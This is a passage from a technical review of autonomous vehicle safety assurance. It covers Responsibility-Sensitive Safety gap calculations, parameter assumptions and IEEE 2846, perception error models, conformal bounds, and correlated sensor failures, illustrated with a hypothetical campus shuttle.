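The first three terms give the distance the following car covers before it stops, if it is accelerating at the worst moment. The last term is the distance the lead car covers before it stops. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | b = 4 m/s² | b = 3 m/s² |
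|---|---|---|
| Distance at constant speed during the response, vρ | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating, ½aρ² | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Braking distance of the following car, (v + aρ)²/(2b) | 55.1 m | 73.5 m |
| Braking distance of the lead car, V²/(2B) | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Safe gap, d | 40.4 m | 58.8 m |

Both columns use the same proof, which shows that a car with this gap will stop in time if its brakes deliver at least b, for any value of b. The columns differ only in the assumed b, and lowering it from 4 to 3 m/s² adds 18 metres to the gap. If the developers assume 4 and wet leaves reduce the true figure to 3, the assumption in the bridge formula is false, and the car may hit the one in front.

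The proof extends from one braking episode to a whole journey by induction. When the gap falls below d, the following car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the episode began with a gap of d, it ends without a collision, and the next episode also begins with a gap of d. When several cars are nearby, the vehicle calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

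*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents RSS as assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove a property of one part assuming that the other parts keep to stated limits. The proof for one car assumes that other drivers follow the five RSS rules, and the car's developers must show that it follows them too, so that others can rely on it. Hasuo can prove the absence of collisions as a theorem, but his argument that the car behaves responsibly remains informal because the five rules are written in ordinary language. Each type of scenario also needs its own condition and proof. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) therefore focuses on modelling and verifying variations of a scenario.

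### Parameters that do not stay fixed

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, accept the mechanics of RSS for common situations but doubt that a vehicle can know the correct values to use. Friction depends on the tyres and on the strip of road beneath them, so the lead car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the following car, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Turning uses grip that would otherwise be available for braking. The lead car may have better brakes or tyres than those fitted at the factory, so B has no certain maximum.

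Slope alone can produce the change in the worked example. A 10 per cent downhill gradient reduces braking by about 1 m/s², so a car whose tyres limit it to 4 m/s² on the flat can brake at only about 3 m/s² on the hill. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in the formal verification of RSS, the model describes each car's position along its lane and leaves out road geometry. The proof can therefore account for a hill only through the values that engineers choose for b and B.

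Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different braking limits, expressed as fractions of g, the acceleration due to gravity. If the lead car can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 g and the following car at 0.6 to 1.0 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the following car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the gap is 695 metres. Across all the cases they calculated, the gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres. A single gap large enough for every road would therefore keep cars more than half a kilometre apart even on a dry summer day.

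They reject putting probability distributions into the formula because this would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also object to choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem". They propose dividing the ODD into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove safety for the worst case within each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has selected the right one. If a ball rolled into the street, the vehicle would switch to a region in which a child is likely to follow.

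Koopman and colleagues concede that this may look like just moving uncertainty around. But it replaces an unanswerable question about the worst braking anywhere with the question of whether this road is icy. Temperature, maps and brake tests can help answer that. The proof is still useless if the vehicle detects the ice only when it brakes. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing between regions to future work.

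This criticism came partly from inside the project. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed Jack Weast. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had themselves said that developers and regulators would need to settle the parameter values together. Another reply, in Hasuo's later account, is to exclude freak events. If a comet stops the lead car dead, the following car is not responsible for the collision. That reply helps with B, which concerns somebody else's car, but not with b, because a vehicle's developers are responsible for how it copes with ice. It also suits a dispute about liability better than a safety case, since a passenger can be hurt in a crash that was another driver's fault.

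### A standard for choosing assumptions

The next step was IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. According to IEEE (2022), Weast chaired the standard's working group for more than two years, until about the time of publication. The standard sets out common driving scenarios and, for each kind of road user, the aspects of motion that developers must bound. For instance, when the vehicle follows another car, developers must assume some maximum for that car's braking. The standard provides a symbol for this maximum, and developers choose its value.

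The value has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which overview slides from IEEE (2022) define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The slides give one precedent from German regulation, which allows developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that limit in the worked example raises the safe gap from 40.4 to 45.4 metres.

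A maximum speed is harder to choose for pedestrians. The slides list speeds from earlier studies, including an average of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at an intersection, a maximum of 4.0 m/s for joggers in a laboratory, and 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of a world-record sprinter. The shuttle's assumed limit of 3 m/s is well above a normal walk but below a fast jog. People jog on campuses often enough to measure, so the limit probably fails IEEE's definition.

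IEEE later published a companion document, IEEE 3321, which IEEE (2025) describes as guidance on finding values for the assumptions, updating them as a scenario unfolds and validating the chosen values. An amendment to IEEE 2846 adds scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version was due that summer. All eight voting members of the group were companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. Regulators attended occasionally as observers, so the hope that they would help choose the numbers has been only partly met.

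Compliance supports the narrow claim that the developers considered the required kinds of behaviour. According to the scope statements on IEEE's working group (*WG*) page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Sequences and frequencies

Most bounds apply to each moment separately. Temporal logic can also express assumptions about the order of events, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". If p means that a pedestrian is on the crossing, then

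□(p → ◇¬p)

states that whenever someone is on the crossing, at some later time nobody is. The shuttle's developers would need something like this to prove that it finishes its route, because otherwise a person might stand in front of it for ever. A typical claim has the form A → G, where A is the assumption about the environment and G the guarantee. An algorithm can sometimes construct a controller that achieves G in every environment satisfying A, a process called synthesis. But A → G is also true whenever A is false, and a careless specification lets the controller exploit this. For example, the shuttle could stop where it blocks the pedestrian's way off the crossing. The formula would be true, and the shuttle would never arrive.

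Few published guarantees state their assumptions in this form. In the survey by Li and colleagues, temporal logics made up 3.0 per cent of the language features needed to write the assumptions down. Assumptions about the environment and the other agents in it received only 7.1 per cent of the tags.

An operational profile assigns probabilities to situations. It is the only one of these forms that can directly support a claim about how often crashes happen, as in Salay and colleagues' calculation for the stopped car. It can also be used to estimate how often a bound will be broken. If somebody runs into the shuttle's path faster than 3 m/s on one trip in 10,000 (an invented figure), a shuttle that makes 40 trips a day will meet such a runner about every 250 days, and a fleet of 250 shuttles will meet about one a day.

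Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so there is little data on them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) lists counts and rates for transitions between the states of an intersection. Some transitions were recorded more than 2,000 times, others once or never. Engineers can estimate the common rates well, but a rate based on a single event is little better than a guess. A profile also goes out of date. The shuttle's profile would change when term started, and probably again once students learned that it always stops for them.

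### Stating where a robot may work

Robots work in places as different as warehouses, farms and burning buildings, and their developers have no equivalent of the highway code on which to base assumptions. *RoboWorld* (Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) observes that roboticists often have restrictions in mind, such as wind strength or room layout, but rarely write them down precisely. RoboWorld, developed by researchers at the University of York and the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, is a controlled language for recording these restrictions. It looks like English but has a fixed grammar that software can interpret. One example in Carvalho's *Roboworld* is "The distance from the nest to the source is greater than 1 m."

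A RoboWorld document has sections for the arena (the area where the robot works), the robot, and other things in the arena. For a firefighting drone, Baxter and colleagues specify a three-dimensional arena with flat ground, one building, any number of fires and a home region. They give a range for the building's size and say only that the home region is on the ground. A final section of "mappings" links events in the control software, such as "fire detected", to the physical situation.

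Software then turns the document into a formal model in several steps:

1. A parser checks each sentence against the grammar. Users can add words for their own project.
2. The tool groups the sentences by subject, so that everything about the building is in one place.
3. Translation rules convert the groups into CyPhyCircus, a mathematical notation for processes that exchange signals and contain continuously changing quantities, such as the drone's position.
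4. The environment model runs in parallel with a model of the control software, and the two synchronise on shared events and on a clock.

The RoboWorld model covers every building that fits the description, so a proof based on it applies to all of them, whereas a simulation shows only one building.

RoboWorld's defaults need care. The default is no wind or rain, so an author who forgets to mention wind has assumed still air without meaning to. If the document gives no starting position, the robot may start anywhere, which makes the proof harder, so an author who forgot to give one will probably notice.

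Baxter and colleagues used the language to remove pointless tests for a rescue drone. They introduced errors into a model of its software and generated 21 sequences of faulty behaviour to test for. In 13 of them, the drone found its target before it had moved. They had documented the assumption that the target was at least 1 metre from the start, so a model checker, which searches a model exhaustively, could rule out those 13 automatically. Two more rounds brought the number of feasible tests to 19. But the method saves effort only if the assumption is true. If a rescue team launches the drone beside a casualty, some of the discarded tests become relevant. The version of the model used for these checks also scales poorly to larger environments, and the team was working on an alternative.

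In workplaces, the operator can often make an assumption true, which is harder on public roads. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes an infrared camera that detects workers, on the assumption that their body heat reaches it through their clothing. In the paper's modular approach, engineers match each component's assumptions to guarantees from other components. Any assumption that no component can satisfy becomes a restriction on use, in this case a rule about clothing. A factory can enforce such a rule, but enforcement is harder in an open work yard with cyclists. Adler and Klaes give such a yard as an example of a setting where engineers may overlook whole types of moving object.

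### Testing the assumptions

The most direct way to test an assumed bound is to compare it with recorded traffic. A single pedestrian who exceeds an assumed maximum speed refutes it, but finding none supports it only for the traffic sampled. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the IEEE 2846 method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated vehicle, looked for four scenarios around it, and recorded the largest values for the other road users.

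In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the lead vehicle was about 2.0 m/s². The German rule allows for five times as much. Certad and colleagues also found that the maximum sideways speed of cyclists towards the car was zero in 73 cases. Cyclists do swerve, and cars do brake harder than 2.0 m/s² in an emergency, but apparently neither happened in front of the drone. The largest value in a few uneventful hours describes ordinary driving, and a safety argument also needs bounds for emergencies. Longer recordings would help if they included emergencies. Even a long record of traffic around human drivers may mislead, because people may behave differently around a driverless vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about simulators, which can be accurate for one driving style and wrong for another.

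Engineers can also derive, or "mine", assumptions from a model. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) starts from a case where a synthesis algorithm could not construct a controller for the robot's task. The failure shows how the environment could prevent the robot from succeeding. Software generates a temporal-logic assumption that excludes this behaviour, translates it into plain language and asks the user to accept or reject it. For example, a delivery robot might ask whether it can assume that nobody will keep the office door shut forever. This method finds assumptions that engineers relied on without noticing. However, the assumptions a proof needs may not match how people behave, and users who want the task done have a reason to accept them.

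Engineers can find hidden assumptions in a formula by trying unusual values. If they use Certad and colleagues' 2.0 m/s² as the lead car's hardest braking in the RSS formula, with b = 4, the safe gap comes out as zero. But two cars that start bumper to bumper will collide if the following car accelerates for half a second while the lead car brakes. The formula compares only where the cars stop, and a following car with better brakes can hit the lead car before then. Koopman and colleagues found this problem while modelling the formula in software, and their corrected version gives a gap of about 1.5 metres. The original proof assumes that the following car brakes less hard than the lead car, but the stated result omits this condition. Hasuo lists it and calls it crucial.

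Automated search extends this approach to whole scenarios. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls the other road users in a simulator and looks for likely behaviour that makes the vehicle crash. Many of the crashes it finds may be unavoidable. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses RSS to classify the vehicle's response at each moment, which helps to separate unavoidable crashes from those in which the vehicle responded badly. If the vehicle responded properly throughout and still crashed, this suggests that another road user broke an assumption, and the developers then have to ask how often real people do the same. The search covers only the kinds of road user in the simulator, so it will miss crashes with skateboarders if the simulator has none.

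### The cost of a cautious assumption

When a test refutes an assumption, the developers usually have to weaken it to allow for more possible events. The weaker assumption is more often true, but the proof then has to cover more cases, so it either supports a weaker claim or requires slower driving. In the RSS example, lowering the assumed braking from 4 to 3 m/s² lengthens the required gap from about 2 to 2.9 seconds of travel at 20 m/s. If traffic leaves no room for the longer gap, both cars have to slow to about 16 m/s for the original 40.4 metres to be enough.

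The shuttle has the same problem with pedestrians. It needs 2.4 seconds to react and stop from 5 m/s, and in that time a person moving at 3 m/s covers 7.2 metres, so the shuttle must allow for everyone within 7.2 metres of its path. If the developers raise the assumed maximum pedestrian speed to 4.6 m/s, the top of the ordinary range for jaywalkers, the distance becomes 11 metres. At a sprinter's 12.4 m/s it is 30 metres, and on a busy campus the shuttle would hardly move. If the shuttle slows to 2.5 m/s, it can stop in 1.4 seconds, and a pedestrian running at 4.6 m/s covers 6.4 metres in that time.

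Excessive caution can also create risks. Other drivers may cut into a long gap, leaving the vehicle too close to the new car ahead. Koopman and colleagues point out that treating every parked car as if it hid a child about to run out would cause permanent gridlock. They suggest starting with weak assumptions and low speeds, below 20 km/h in many conditions, then permitting faster driving in each micro-ODD once engineers have validated tighter bounds for it.

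## Sensor models and perception error models

The shuttle can use a limit on how fast pedestrians move only if it detects them. Claim 2 in its argument tree is that the world model contains every relevant pedestrian and never places one more than half a metre too far away. To support that claim, the developers need to describe the errors that the sensors and perception software make. Engineers describe these errors in several ways, which need different data and support different claims.

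| Description | Data it needs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Repeated readings of targets at known distances | A working sensor measures distance with a stated spread |
| Confusion matrix | Labelled images or scans, sorted by distance and condition | The detector finds a stated share of pedestrians in those conditions |
| Perception error model with correlation over time | Labelled recordings in time order | The simulated shuttle stops in a stated share of encounters despite realistic errors |
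| Hard bound | An argument from physics or design, as well as tests | The error never exceeds a stated limit |
| Conformal bound | A calibration set that resembles future use | The error stays within a limit in at least a stated share of cases |

### Noise on a reading

The simplest sensor model adds a random error to the true value:

y = x + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Here x is the true distance to a pedestrian, y is the reading, and ε is an error drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.1 metres, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million to a reading that is too long by half a metre (five standard deviations) or more.

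Real sensors also make errors that do not fit the bell shape. In a dropout, the sensor gives no reading at all, for example because a dark coat absorbs the laser light. In a false return, it measures something else, such as a raindrop in front of the pedestrian or the wall behind him. A mixture of three cases describes this better:

- with probability 1 − a − b, a Gaussian reading around x
- with probability a, no reading
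- with probability b, a false reading from some other distribution

Suppose one laser beam in 1,000 passes the edge of the pedestrian's sleeve and reflects off the wall. Errors of more than half a metre are then about 3,500 times as common as the Gaussian model predicts. Engineers who discard these readings as outliers when estimating σ will not notice the problem.

Damaged and badly adjusted sensors add further errors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners) into five groups by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. The cause affects which standard applies. A lidar whose laser is losing power has a fault under ISO 26262, while fog that scatters the beam of a working lidar comes under ISO 21448. Possenti and colleagues also released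 software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. The shuttle's developers could use it to see how their perception software responds when reflections cause the radar to detect objects that are not there ("ghosts"). The routines only imitate the symptoms of faults, so the developers would still need field data on how often each fault occurs.

Intermittent faults are especially hard to deal with. Molloy and McDermid observe that cameras now rarely fail completely, but that manufacturers control intermittent failures less well. They also note that faults in a camera's analogue parts are hard for software to detect during operation.

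### Detection rates by distance and condition

Additive noise describes errors in a measurement, but a detector also has to decide whether anyone is there. A confusion matrix records how often it reports each class of object for each true class:

C(i, j) = P(the detector reports j | the truth is i).

For the shuttle, the pedestrian row might read 95 per cent "pedestrian", 2 per cent "cyclist" and 3 per cent "nothing" (invented figures). Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may do little harm if the shuttle brakes for both, so the 3 per cent rate of missed pedestrians matters most.

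In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use such a matrix to calculate the probability that a car meets its safety requirements when a pedestrian is on the sidewalk. They combine the matrix with the car's controller in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. They also show how the probability changes with the detector's precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that it reports). They describe the matrix as a statistical average, and an average over all distances can be badly wrong for the distance at which the shuttle has to brake.

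Real detectors are much less likely to find distant objects than near ones. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The lidar detector found 60 per cent of all the objects, 84 per cent of those within 10 metres and 38 per cent of those beyond 50 metres. The camera detector found 81 per cent within 10 metres and 23 per cent beyond 50 metres. The lidar detector also missed a larger share of pedestrians (51 per cent) than of cars (28 per cent).

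These rates are not forecasts for a current vehicle, because both detectors are a few years old and the test judged each frame separately and counted a detected object as missed if the detector put it in the wrong place. The variation with distance is more useful than the exact figures, because a developer who quoted the overall 60 per cent would understate performance close to the vehicle and overstate it far away.

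Developers therefore need separate matrices for different conditions. *Methodology for a Statistical Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares how strongly properties of the object and its surroundings influence the errors of camera and lidar detectors. This comparison can help developers choose which conditions to separate. Five distance bands, four kinds of weather and three levels of light already make 60 matrices, and the one covering distant pedestrians in heavy rain at dusk will probably be based on very few examples.

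### Errors that last

A confusion matrix gives the probability of a miss in one frame, but a crash usually requires many consecutive misses, as in the calculation by Salay and colleagues. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) explain that driver-assistance systems typically react only to information that is consistent over several measurement cycles, so an error in a single cycle usually does no harm.

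Misses cluster because their causes last longer than a frame. Berk and colleagues distinguish two time scales. A low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can affect a sensor for a few seconds, so one miss is more likely to be followed by another. The general weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes the overall error rate. Standard formulas for counting errors assume independent errors and a constant error rate, and neither assumption holds for these sensors.

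A simple model of clustering has two numbers. Let a be the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian after missing him in the previous frame, and b the probability that it misses him after detecting him. In the long run, the share of frames with a miss is

m = b / (1 − a + b).

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.0105, the detector misses 5 per cent of frames. The probability that it misses a given frame and the next four is 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 49. If misses were independent, the probability would be 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million. At ten frames a second, five misses last half a second, in which the shuttle travels 2.5 metres.

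Errors in position can persist in the same way. A common model is

eₜ₊₁ = φeₜ + ηₜ,

where eₜ is the error at time t, φ is the share of it that carries over to the next frame, and ηₜ is a new random error. If φ is zero, averaging ten readings reduces the typical error by 68 per cent. If φ is 0.9, the reduction is only 15 per cent, because the ten readings are mostly wrong in the same direction.

Engineers can use such formulas to build a perception error model for a simulator. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) give a procedure in *PEM* for fitting these models to data. They tried it with the open-source driving system Apollo and the nuScenes dataset, then ran virtual tests of vehicles with a camera, a lidar or both. Engineers have to refit the model whenever the perception software changes.

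The two-number model still leaves out permanent blind spots, like that of the system that cannot detect red cars. In the model, the probability of a run of misses falls by a fifth with each further frame, but a blind spot lasts for the whole encounter. To represent blind spots, developers would have to give different pedestrians different values of a and b. That requires recordings of many people rather than longer recordings of the same few.

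### What an average score leaves out

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, with 100 frames of each. One detector misses each pedestrian in one frame. Another misses one pedestrian in all 100 frames but detects the other 99 in every frame. Both have an average accuracy of 99 per cent. The first detector delays the shuttle's response by at most a tenth of a second, but with the second, the shuttle can hit the pedestrian it never detects.

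Widely used metrics have similar gaps. The CLEAR metrics, which date from 2006, measure how precisely and accurately software tracks objects. According to *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), these metrics do not account for how long the software took to detect an object or how relevant the object was. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) says the metrics of its time were inadequate for deciding whether perception is good enough for the planner to make safe decisions. It cites the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where the planning software could not handle realistic perception errors.

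Even a small perception error can be dangerous if it leads the vehicle to the wrong decision. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stopped car 150 metres ahead. If the stopped car is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the approaching car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the stopped car is at the roadside, the approaching car does not need to brake hard. The two positions differ by five metres, which is less than 3.5 per cent of the distance between the cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane, in units of lane width.

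They also judge a sensing system by how much worse its errors make the chosen action. Let Q(s, u) score action u in the true situation s, and let π(s) be the action with the best score. The system is acceptable if

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

where ŝ is the situation according to the sensors, ε is the tolerable loss and δ is the tolerable share of failures. They use this test for comfort. For safety, they count two kinds of mistake: misses, where a dangerous situation looks safe, and ghosts, where a safe situation looks dangerous.

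Such measures relate perception errors to their consequences, but they depend on the planner. If the shuttle's developers change its braking rule, errors that were harmless may become dangerous, and the developers have to recalculate the scores.

### Hard bounds and conformal bounds

A hard bound states a limit that the error never exceeds, such as

x̂ − x ≤ 0.5 metres, for every pedestrian within the ODD.

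A bound on perception error is the most convenient form of error model for a safety argument, because a proof about braking can use it directly, but it is also the hardest to justify. Physics can limit some errors, such as the rounding in a lidar's timer. Engineers have no comparable argument that a neural network will detect every person, and tests can only show that the bound has held so far.

Conformal prediction, a method from statistics, gives up "never" in return for a guarantee that developers can derive from data. The shuttle's developers could apply it in four steps, here with invented numbers:

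1. They record 19 encounters with pedestrians and note, for each, the largest distance by which the world model put the person too far away. A person whom the shuttle missed altogether counts as an infinite error.
2. They sort the errors. In metres, these are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.90.
3. They choose the share of encounters to cover, here 90 per cent, and calculate k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounding up if necessary. With n = 19, k is 18.
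4. They take the 18th smallest error, 0.48 metres, as the bound.

This works because the error in a 20th encounter of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The error is within the bound if it takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 per cent. The argument does not depend on a bell-shaped distribution or any knowledge of the neural network.

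Higher coverage needs more data. For 95 per cent coverage, k is 19 and the bound is 0.90 metres. For 99 per cent, k would be 20, which is more than the number of recorded errors, so the developers would need at least 99 encounters. To cover all but one encounter in 10,000, they would need at least 9,999.

The guarantee holds only while future encounters resemble the recorded ones. The example uses a single error from each encounter because frames from the same encounter resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other encounters. With only 19 recorded encounters, there is also about an 8 per cent chance that they happened to be so easy that the resulting bound covers less than 80 per cent of future ones.

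A bound can also have the right coverage on average but too little in the conditions that matter. If one encounter in ten happens in rain, a bound that covers 95 per cent of dry encounters and 45 per cent of wet ones still covers 90 per cent overall.

The 0.48-metre bound is just inside the half-metre limit in claim 2, but it does not support the claim as written. Claim 2 uses the word "never", and the error can exceed this bound in one encounter in ten. The developers would have to add a probability to the claim, then show that the shuttle can tolerate that many larger errors.

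### Bounds that depend on the surroundings

A single bound has to cover the worst conditions in the ODD. If heavy rain increases the shuttle's distance error to 2 metres, a bound of 2 metres would make the shuttle brake early on dry days too. Developers can avoid this by letting the bound vary with the conditions.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, let it vary with the true state, such as an aircraft's position on its approach to a runway. They fit one curve, c(x), to the typical estimate in state x, and another, r(x), so that a chosen share of estimates satisfies

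|x̂ − c(x)| ≤ r(x).

They then use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples, n. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share is at most g below the measured share if

n = −ln δ / (2g²).

For a gap of one percentage point and 99 per cent confidence, n is about 23,000. Strictly, the inequality applies to a bound that engineers chose before seeing the samples, but the algorithm fits the bound to those same samples, so careful developers would check the fitted bound on new samples. The method reveals rare errors no better than a conformal bound does, and it too assumes that the samples represent future use.

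A bound that depends on the true state is difficult to use while driving, because the vehicle does not know the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn the bound around. If M(x) is the set of estimates that perception might give in state x, then

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

is the set of true states that could lie behind an estimate y. The vehicle acts on the most dangerous state in this set. In heavy rain, the shuttle would treat a pedestrian shown 10 metres ahead as possibly 8 metres ahead and start to brake. It needs 7 metres to stop, so it would keep its clearance of 1 metre.

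Miao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated cars that used cameras to follow a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead in various kinds of weather. They learned the sets of possible states from data with a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty. In 45 scenarios the original system broke a safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of these, and it increased the time to complete the corrected scenarios by only 2.8 per cent on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the true state was outside the learned set, which would mean that the bound was wrong in more than a quarter of the scenarios where the original system was unsafe. The method also depends on experts to name the features of the surroundings that affect perception, so it would not account for a cause of error that they overlooked.

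Another approach is to treat the error rates themselves as uncertain. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed bounds and single known distributions are too rigid for new surroundings. They use data to estimate a range for each error probability. For the shuttle, the chance of missing a pedestrian 10 to 20 metres away might be between 3 and 8 per cent, and engineers would calculate the risk using the worst value in each range.

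When the system moves to a new place, Peper and colleagues collect data there and estimate the probability that the error rates still fall within the old ranges. They might report, for example, 95 per cent confidence that the ranges apply and that, if they do, the shuttle meets its requirement in at least 99 per cent of encounters. If the shuttle moved to a campus with darker streets and the new data showed more misses, the first figure would fall, a sign to the developers that their evidence no longer fits. Peper and colleagues have tested the method only on an artificial route-following task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill.

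### Sensors that fail together

If one sensor is not reliable enough, developers can add another. If their failures are independent, two sensor channels that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 will both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. Developers could then test each channel separately with a realistic amount of data, instead of waiting for both to miss the same pedestrian.

In Mobileye's safety proposal, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake in 10⁹ hours of driving, a rate they consider impractical to confirm by direct testing. They propose three subsystems, based on different technologies, that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. A dangerous situation goes unnoticed only if at least two subsystems miss it.

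The subsystems do not have to be perfectly independent. For every pair, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses),

where c is a constant, equal to 1 if the misses are independent. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each of the three pairs fails with probability at most cp², so the vote fails with probability at most 3cp². Ghosts add the same amount, for a total of 6cp². With c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the total is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Each subsystem then needs about 10⁵ hours of test data, not 10⁹.

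Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to physical differences between the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but they expect it to make the camera miss objects and the lidar report ghosts, and the calculation counts these two kinds of error separately. This reasoning is plausible but incomplete. Possenti and colleagues note that fog and rain also weaken a lidar's signal, so the camera and lidar can both miss the same pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer no measurements of c.

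The system design also has to keep the channels separate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that vehicles traditionally combine camera, radar and lidar data in a single channel. The sensors then overlap but are not independent, so mud on the camera lens can corrupt the combined picture. The paper favours separate subsystems, so that a vehicle could still operate safely on radar and lidar alone.

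Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate how much a little dependence matters. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of two channels, each with a small failure probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

If p is 1 in 10,000 and ρ is only 0.01, the channels fail together about once in a million cases, 100 times as often as independent channels would. In Mobileye's calculation, where p is 10⁻⁵, the same correlation makes c about 1,000 and raises the total to 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times the target.

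Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between neural networks on small image collections. Two networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 if they learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 if they learned from different ones. Changing the structure of one network made almost no difference. To roughly imitate different sensors, the researchers showed five networks a three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, and the correlation fell to about 0.25. Special training reduced it to 0.15 but made some networks much less accurate.

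These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small and made errors far more often than would be acceptable in a safety system, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar. Their formula does not depend on the experiments. Neither does their finding that developers need about as much data to show statistically that ρ is low enough as they need to test the whole system directly. The redundancy argument therefore reduces testing only if something other than statistics, such as the physics of the sensors, supports independence.

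The detectors that Cao and colleagues compared provide more realistic evidence. Their counts also show how often both detectors missed the same object. The fourth and last columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
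| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

In every distance band, the two detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Distance is a common cause, since both have difficulty detecting distant objects, but it does not explain the correlation within each band. Object size and obstruction probably contribute, since a pedestrian behind a parked van, for example, is hidden from both sensors.

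The correlation of 0.16 at short range is the most relevant to the shuttle. If it also applied to two channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases, they would fail together about once in 62,000 cases. It may not apply, because the rare failures of a very good system may have different causes from the common failures of these detectors. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Gottschalk and colleagues tested radar, which Mobileye's argument relies on in bad weather.

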